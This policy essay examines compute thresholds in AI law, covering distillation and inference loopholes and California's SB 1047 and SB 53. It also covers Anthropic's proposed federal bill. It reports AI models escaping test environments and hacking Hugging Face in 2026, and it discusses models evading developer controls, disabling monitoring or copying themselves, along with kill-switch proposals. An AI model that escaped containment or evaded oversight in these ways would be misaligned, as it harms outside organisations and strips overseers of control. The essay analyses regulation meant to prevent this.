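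Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a second way to gain capability with little extra training compute. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI used this method for o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, the older model on which it was probably based. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1 scored 77 per cent and GPT-4o scored 48 per cent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, o1 scored 95 per cent and GPT-4o scored 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. However, o1 also used more computation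 to answer each question, so training did not produce the whole gain.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek tested it before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent, and this training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), reasoning methods let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold and reach the same performance. For example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million, cutting its total operations to about a ninth. Epoch AI warns that the saving is a rough estimate and varies between tests. The European rules add up the operations from both stages as if they were equally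 productive.

The saving in compute may not last. Developers increased the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, but they could do this only while it was a small part of the total. Once it takes up much of the budget, tripling it means nearly tripling the whole budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected reasoning training to reach that point within about a year and the compute used for leading models to start growing again, unless developers ran short of good training data.

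Distillation is a third method, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's estimated probability for every possible next word, which gives it more information than the one word that actually came next. An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT language model and took about 3 per cent of the compute. Meta used Llama 4 Behemoth to teach the two smaller Llama 4 models. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of up to about ten.

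A capable student model can fall below the European threshold because the count leaves out the teacher model's compute. This is a serious gap in a law meant to prevent misuse, because customers would have access to the student. For loss of control, the teacher matters more, and a threshold could still cover it if the law also applied to models that a company keeps for itself.

Finally, developers and users can also use compute after training, when a model answers a question. With more of this inference compute, a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning or produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A system built on a model trained with 10^24 operations could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. In mathematics and programming,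 they estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold attaches any duty to inference.

Heavy inference is expensive because the developer pays for the extra computation with every answer, but pays for training only once. A company serving millions of customers can't multiply the cost of each answer by 1,000. A company using a model for its own research might do so, as might a hostile state with one important target.

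Tools also make models more capable after training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's models use files, databases and other programs and makes them much better at writing software. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer can run hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task, and ask whether such a group is less dangerous than a single large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

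### The best models and the largest runs

GPT-5 was the clearest test of the claim that the largest training runs would produce the best models. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that trend would have required 10^27 operations for GPT-5's pre-training. OpenAI instead chose a smaller model and put more effort into post-training. It has not published the compute totals, but Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

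Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year, so GPT-5 was about a year's normal progress ahead of GPT-4.5 despite using less compute. The smaller o1-mini, at 2.16, was also slightly ahead of GPT-4.5, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Because the scale combines different abilities, and many of the tests reward the step-by-step problem-solving that reasoning training improves most, it may understate GPT-4.5's other abilities.

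According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations if GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, but some of those runs, including Behemoth, did not produce a model clearly better than its rivals. Meanwhile, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

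The European threshold of 10^25 operations still caught most of these models. The American threshold of 10^26 would have missed many of them, and it remained a poor guide to the leading models after 2025. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The American threshold's most serious failure for AGI preparation would have been that the companies with the most capable models could have had little to report about them. Biden's separate requirement to report large computing clusters would have worked better, because it applied to companies with enough chips for a very large training run, whatever they trained.

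### A forecast of the number of models

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many in four steps:

1. They projected the world's total compute for AI. It had grown 6.3-fold a year for training from 2017 to 2023, and another forecaster expected 3.4-fold growth in future. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold.
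2. They assigned 40 per cent of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the next two years. The rest would go to experiments and to running finished models.
3. They assumed that the largest run each year would take between 5 and 50 per cent of the training compute.
4. They divided the remaining training compute among smaller models as developers had done in the past. In 2023 about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

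They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table shows the median results.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 operations, total by end of year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 operations, total by end of year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

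The gap between the first two rows and the last is partly due to the first two being running totals, while the last counts only new models. In 2028 alone, about 48 new models would pass 10^25, roughly three times the 15 that would be within a factor of ten of the largest. The uncertainty is large, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306 for the total number of models above 10^25 in 2028.

Kumar and Manning tested the method by "forecasting" 2020 to 2023, and the actual numbers fell within their ranges. This is weak evidence because they had used data from those years to build the method. The later record is more encouraging. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. Epoch AI later counted 33 models that were probably above 10^25 up to mid-2025, which also fits the method's median of 45 by the end of that year.

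A fixed compute threshold can cover too many models and still miss some of the best. More models cross it as compute gets cheaper. On Clark's estimate, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million in early 2024. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, they will cost less than $3 million in early 2028, so a mid-sized company could pass the European threshold by training an ordinary model with ordinary methods. Yet a leading laboratory could distil a much better model with 8 × 10^24 operations, let it reason for longer, and stay below the threshold.

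When a threshold covers too many models, examiners must read reports on dozens of unremarkable ones and have less time for the few that show new abilities. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or remove some models from the rules.

### Moving or mending the threshold

Regulators could remove some models from coverage by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that a threshold set at a tenth of that run would cover a steady 15 or so new models a year. But officials would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. And if a company trained a mediocre model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a better model trained with 10^26 would no longer be covered. Like the AI Act's moving standard, a relative threshold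 is also poorly suited to addressing misuse.

Hooker proposes a different relative rule, under which officials would examine the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures. The European Union measures poverty risk in a similar way, counting people whose income is below 60 per cent of the median. Hooker argues that a predictable supply of models would help the new AI safety institutes build technical skill. This is an advantage over the American threshold, which gave officials few or no released models to practise on. But the law would have to say which models belong in the ranking. Hugging Face alone listed more than a million at the end of 2024, and 5 per cent of those would be more than 50,000.

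Pistillo and Villalobos would keep the fixed numbers but count more of what developers do. Their proposals, written for Biden's order and the AI Act, set a separate rule for each technique:

- **Fine-tuning**, or further training of a finished model, would count under the American threshold if it used more than 15 per cent of the original compute. On a published scaling law, 14.4 per cent more compute cuts a model's loss by 2 per cent, about the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation.
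- **Distillation** and similar reuse would lower the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. Alternatively, the law could cover any student with a teacher above the threshold.
- **Model expansion**, in which a developer enlarges a trained model with new parameters and trains it further, saves between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. It would lower the threshold to half or a fifth of its usual value.
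- **Inference** far above the usual amount would count as the training compute it replaces. A model trained with 10^24 operations that used 1,000 times the usual inference would count as about 10^26.

These corrections would make the count fairer but much less simple. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their savings come from experiments designed for other purposes. The inference rule would be especially hard to apply because users can change how long a model thinks for each question, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) similarly proposes adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each multiplied by a weight. Lawmakers would need to choose the weights, and the right ones differ between fields such as programming and chemistry.

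Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a problem that no weight would solve. Developers may build models that continue learning while people use them. Counting all the computation during use as training would eventually put every popular model over the threshold, while counting none of it would leave out whatever the models learned.

Officials could instead stop counting compute and test for dangerous abilities directly. Hooker's index would include tests matched to the risks a government names. Besides the cost to start-ups, Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would have a reason not to look for danger if finding it brought them under the law. This could leave officials worse informed, because governments depend on companies for much of what they know about new models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the developer, may arise during training,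 when they are hardest to measure. Capability tests therefore work better as a requirement for companies the law already covers than as a way to decide which companies it covers.

### Regulating the company

In a proposal published with the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, in July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying the law to companies rather than to individual models. Their sample text would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the past year, or planned to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the list of leading models.

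They compare AI developers with banks. A regulator can approve a drug once, because a pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's safe product can become risky if the bank later fails, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company can likewise create danger without training a large model. It might let a rival government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, or use a misaligned model to build and monitor other models.

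Spending would also have tracked OpenAI's progress better than the operation count did. GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, which a count of one model's training operations leaves out.

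This kind of law suits the dangers of AGI-scale systems better than the danger of misuse. An official could ask how a company uses its models internally, even if it doesn't sell them. But a small company that distilled a capable model for a few million dollars and published its weights would be exempt, although criminals could use the model freely. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this kind of limit, since they propose their law for risks at the frontier and would leave many known harms to other laws. Their spending figure would also be hard to apply, because companies could divide their research among subsidiaries unless the law treated them as a group, and auditors would have to decide which projects count as general-purpose AI.

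Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a hybrid, in which a single model crossing a compute threshold brings the developer's other risky activities under the law. Officials could still estimate before training whether a model would cross the threshold, and a company could not escape the rules simply by making its next model smaller. If GPT-4.5 had crossed such a threshold, OpenAI would have had duties for GPT-5 as well.

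## 2024 to November 2026: California's 10^26 line, from veto to the Hugging Face hack

The European Act leaves officials unsure what power they have over a model that a company keeps for its own use. California's lawmakers twice wrote rules for such models, first in a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 and then in a weaker law that he signed in 2025. California law reaches much of the industry because the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies, according to the Governor of California's office (2025).

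### SB 1047 and scope by size

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The text in the AGORA database of AI laws, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, also covers models made by fine-tuning a covered model if the extra computing costs more than $10 million.

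When Wiener wrote the bill, its two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million, came to nearly the same thing, since Clark had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $104 million. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every 2.1 years, 10^26 operations would have cost about $48 million by the summer of 2026, and a developer would have needed about 2.1 × 10^26 to spend $100 million. The cost test would therefore have raised the threshold a little every year without official action, which neither Biden's rule nor the European one could do. That would have kept down the number of covered models, but the bill would have missed more of the strong models that developers were learning to train cheaply.

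Officials could also have adjusted the number of operations. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have created a Board of Frontier Models and required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

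Wiener and his allies defended the bill mainly as a guard against misuse. Its findings warned that AI could help people create and spread biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, as well as tools for cyberattacks. The "critical harms" the bill aimed to prevent were mass casualties from such weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and damage on the same scale from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. Supporters added that the leading companies had already promised at the White House to do much of what the bill required.

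The bill's duties went further than this defence suggested. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut everything down, including the training run. The bill also required yearly outside audits and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Being able to halt a training run is useful if a model starts to act on its own, but does almost nothing against a terrorist with a chatbot. SB 1047 was thus a fairly pure case of the preparatory argument, in which lawmakers worried about weapons would have given the state a tool for dealing with loss of control.

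The bill passed both chambers, but OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill, as Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, he argued that by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, while it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

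This was a good objection to a bill whose supporters defended it by citing the danger of weapons, since a small program that designs toxins may help a poisoner more than a large chatbot does. It is a much weaker objection to a rule meant to keep AI under control, because a protein model doesn't deceive its developer or carry out AI research. Newsom preferred to regulate AI by how people use it, which would also miss anything a model does before anyone uses it. He might have had more trouble making this argument if the bill's supporters had talked about shutdown as much as weapons, though there is no way to know whether he would still have vetoed the bill.

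### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to study the question. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It prefers training compute to other measures of the resources used to build a model, but says compute works better in combination with other measures. It does not favour thresholds based on general features of a company, such as its number of employees. It advises lawmakers to make sure they can change a threshold later, and replace compute if it stops being useful.

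A year before the break-in at Hugging Face, Newsom's advisory group wrote that evidence of two dangers had grown even since its March 2025 draft: that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that developers could lose control of their models.

Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for their safeguards. The compute threshold stayed at 10^26, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Lawmakers replaced the cost test with a test of the developer's annual revenue, which the committee said was meant to avoid overburdening start-ups.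 The revenue threshold was $100 million in July 2025 and $500 million by September.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a short report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Large frontier developer | The same, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates | Also publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months |

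The framework must describe the capability thresholds at which the developer thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what the developer does when a model reaches one. This resembles Heim and Koessler's scheme, except that in California each company sets its own capability thresholds.

Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from staying under the threshold by splitting itself up. But revenue is the wrong measure for anyone worried about AGI-scale systems, because a laboratory that keeps its best model in-house earns nothing from it. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model with 10^27 operations, it would have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using the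 model internally. A spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would cover it.

An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Amendments in September also removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology will send the Legislature recommendations once a year, starting in January 2027, and only a new law can change the 10^26 threshold. That makes it less adaptable than three earlier thresholds. The Commerce Department could have changed Biden's by itself, the European Commission can change the one in the AI Act, and SB 1047 would have let an agency change California's. Newsom's experts had asked for an adaptable threshold only three months before the amendments.

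The committee's analysis lists the other concessions that Wiener made to the bill's opponents:

- The independent audits due to start in 2030 disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest "large" developer.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use went from public documents to confidential summaries.
- Developers no longer had to report certain kinds of incident unless someone had actually come to harm.

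*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill and OpenAI opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

Newsom most likely accepted the number he had objected to because putting a harmless model above the line now had much smaller consequences. Under SB 1047, the company would have faced audits and possible lawsuits over the model's release, while under SB 53 it mostly has to do some paperwork. But his worry about a false sense of security applied equally to SB 53, which still left out small and specialised models.

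New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with one of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have closed the gap that the European rules leave for small models trained by large ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to SB 53, and California's $500 million revenue test replaced the spending test. New York still requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In June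 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the three into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Why the state did not have to hear about the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 faced its first serious test about seven months after it took effect. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. OpenAI made the incident public, though California's law did not require it to.

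Pho reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Because the law is built around 10^26 operations, the state could have meant either that the models were too small or that the event was not serious enough. Lawmakers would fix those two problems in different ways.

The Assembly committee's analysis lists the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that SB 53 requires developers to report. The break-in fits none of them well.

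| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below this scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | A loss of control, but with no reported death or injury |
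| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the last of these is open to much argument. The models did get past OpenAI's controls, but escaping through a security weakness is not necessarily deception, and a lawyer could also dispute whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of killing 50 people. The state evidently decided that the episode did not qualify.

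Newsom's response also points to the definition of an incident as the gap in the law. In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, he asked officials to consider updating that definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", so that it would cover the events that "large frontier developers" had recently reported. "Large frontier developer" is the statute's term for a company that has passed both the 10^26 and the $500 million tests, so Newsom was treating these companies as already covered. The order does not mention the compute threshold, and changing the definition of an incident would not have brought the recent events within the law if the threshold had been the obstacle.

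So the definition alone was enough to exclude the break-in. The threshold may also have excluded some of the cases, because a developer only has to report incidents that involve its frontier models, and a covered company can own many models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the two models that escaped. Anthropic is a more worrying case, because Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 fell below 10^26. If one of those models broke into another company's computers, Anthropic would not have to report it under SB 53, even if lawmakers rewrote the list of incidents.

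OpenAI instead said the gap concerned the stage of development, and asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Most of what SB 53 requires companies to publish depends on a model's release, but incident reports don't. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run of the necessary size, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. One point in favor of OpenAI's reading is that a model halfway through training might not yet have reached 10^26 operations.

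According to Pho, Wiener now says Newsom should have gone with the original bill, SB 1047. That bill would probably have done better here. It required a report within 72 hours if a covered model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. But SB 1047 had the same 10^26 test as SB 53, plus a cost test, so it would not have covered a cheaply trained model either.

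SB 53 does require large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Biden's order had no such rule, and the European rules apply to internal models only in some circumstances. California officials may have read a warning about escapes before July, but the summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't tell.

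The law also gives companies' own promises some legal force, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule by not publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control, for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the state can seek a fine without having to show that the models were dangerous. A company that had promised less would not face that fine, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

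### From incident reports to shutdown orders

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had fought SB 53 a year earlier, became the first large AI company to ask for a stronger version of it. OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and it wanted developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents and strengthen security throughout development so that models could not get around internal controls.

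Constantin notes that OpenAI defined serious incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly and would have been a clear improvement. But it would leave out a model that quietly disabled its developer's monitoring, or copied itself to another machine inside the company, without touching an outsider's data. Those events would be more important for an official preparing for AGI-scale systems to hear about, since they might come before an escape.

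Newsom's order four weeks later was broader. He gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on whether four changes to state law were feasible and would work:

- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers, to carry out periodic audits and evaluations
- having independent verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file
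- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident

Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the kill switch came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before. The checks on whether the switch works are a sensible addition. A developer can switch off the copies of a model that it controls, but not a copy that someone has stolen or that the model has placed elsewhere, so the switch has to work before a copy escapes.

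That September Newsom also signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a laboratory to submit to an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 lets the state certify independent organisations to check AI models, and a developer that uses one can mention it in court if it is later sued over harm. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its certification criteria. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, which they must join from 2029. Compulsory audits would therefore depend on a profession that the state has only begun to organise.

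*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report answering Newsom's four questions, came out on 18 November. The agency had consulted four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, the law professor Gillian Hadfield, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political philosopher Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. The state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies. Developers would need independent testing during training and development as well as at release, and verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

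These would be far stronger powers than any American government has had under a compute threshold. Biden's officials could only ask questions, and SB 53 added requirements for publication and incident reporting. An emergency shutdown order could stop a model that its developer had never released, which the European Commission may be unable to do because its powers mostly concern the market. A cap on self-improvement would be a form of pacing, like the limit on yearly growth in capability that OpenAI's founders floated in 2023, except that the state would impose it.

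The recommendations in the governor's summary would not change the 10^26 threshold. They would apply the baseline standards to "all AI companies". If the Legislature took that phrase literally, the threshold would matter much less, and the law would address the objection in Newsom's veto message that a rule for the largest models ignores dangerous small ones. But the law would still need some way to determine which companies face the full set of checks, since a start-up can't afford continuous independent testing.

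Compute would be a poor filter for the cap on self-improvement in particular, because a model that is good at research could design a successor that needs fewer operations to train, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example. A regulator would have to know how much of a company's research its models were doing, which the finished model's operation count doesn't show. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists self-improvement among the problems California still has to address, along with getting enough information about serious incidents and increasing the supply of qualified evaluators.

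The reasons officials give have shifted along with the powers they want. In 2024 the findings of SB 1047 were about weapons and cyberattacks. In SB 53, a catastrophic risk can come from expert-level help with a weapon, from a model that commits a cyberattack or other serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or from a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Two of those three concern what a model does by itself. Newsom's order of September 2026 still began with misuse, citing apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, but it gave more space to agents that had defeated companies' security and hacked other firms, in some cases undetected for months. In November his office justified the new proposals by citing the dozens of recent escapes and the prospect of AI building AI, and warned of "a loss of human visibility into and control of AI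 technology development".

Lawmakers had written loss of control into SB 53 before the escapes, but they defined the incidents that companies must report so narrowly that a real loss of control did not count. The subject became a priority only after an actual break-in, which the state learned of because OpenAI chose to disclose it. SB 53 then helped Newsom's officials produce detailed proposals in two months, because it had given them defined terms to amend, companies already filing documents that an auditor could check, and an emergency office with some experience of receiving those documents. That office has also begun to hire specialists. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has moved there from Oxford. Two people who worked on the same report have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, a sign of the competition the state faces for staff.

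None of the November proposals is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on them, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Moses points out that an ordinary California bill takes effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028. An urgency clause would let it take effect sooner but needs two-thirds of the votes. The federal Justice Department has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's.

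The threshold is under separate review. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the department has invited public comment on all three. If the Legislature widens the list of reportable incidents but leaves the threshold at 10^26 operations, a company whose model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train could know that the model had broken into Hugging Face and still have no duty to tell the state.

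## June to December 2026: lower thresholds and plans to slow AI development

In the summer of 2026, people inside the American AI industry began openly calling for rules about AI that does its own research. They disagreed about whether the number of training operations should determine which companies the rules covered. In December, Anthropic disclosed how little compute it had used to train most of its recent models, which made the case for a threshold of 10^26 operations much weaker.

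### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

In June Anthropic proposed a federal law that would start at 10^25 operations, the European threshold and a tenth of California's. The proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Automated research counts as a risk where it could speed up or worsen the other three. Biden's order did not mention automated research, although the ability to do AI research is part of what would make a system AGI-scale.

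The law would cover companies that develop models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Because of the spending test, it could cover a laboratory that sells nothing, which has few duties under California's revenue test.

Covered companies would have to test their models for the four risks and publish the results. At least every six months, they would also report on the overall risk from their models, including any model used only in-house that was substantially more dangerous than the ones on sale. Within six months of the law's passage, each company would have to engage an independent evaluator with access to its most capable models and to the unredacted reports. Anthropic expected the compute test to become outdated and suggested that lawmakers might later add a threshold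 based on capabilities.

The proposal's definition of a reportable incident had the same weakness as SB 53's. Loss of control would count only if it caused death or injury, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, even with a lower compute threshold.

Anthropic then took a draft bill to Congress. Politico obtained the draft and described it on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June plan, was not a ground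 for blocking a model.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, but it adopted one of the milder options the framework had offered lawmakers. Under the broader options, an agency could also have stopped a company from releasing further models if the company had skipped its evaluation or used an unqualified evaluator. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would have required the government to prove an imminent catastrophe in court and would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic called the part that would have overridden state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

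The word "imminent" matters more for AGI-scale systems than for weapons. If a model does most of the design work on its successor, the danger may be serious long before anyone could show a judge that 50 deaths are imminent.

### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, was already arguing with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in August. He accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) quotes his warning that mandatory testing would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. The article countered that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000.

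Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he himself thought it "too powerful to centralize". This gives some support to the old worry about attention hazards, since two people can agree that a technology is enormously powerful and draw opposite conclusions about whether to slow it down.

Sacks objected to the draft bill's scope. On 17 October he asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier, and wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post). On 30 November, after Amodei had again asked Congress for a law, Sacks argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used to train the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). He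 said that small firms would bear the costs, while large ones could absorb them.

Sacks is right that the compute test alone would reach small firms. If computing has kept getting cheaper at the usual rate since Clark's estimate, 10^25 operations cost about $4 million by the end of 2026, an amount many start-ups can raise. Kumar and Manning expected the number of models above 10^25 to pass 100 during 2027.

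But a start-up that spends $4 million on a training run would fall far short of either size condition. The technology newsletter Newcomer made this point in reply to Sacks, writing that the companies Anthropic had in mind were "not exactly mom-and-pop" operations. If the bill kept the framework's conditions, as the spokesperson's statement implies, it would have covered far fewer developers than the European law does at the same number of operations, because the European threshold has no size condition.

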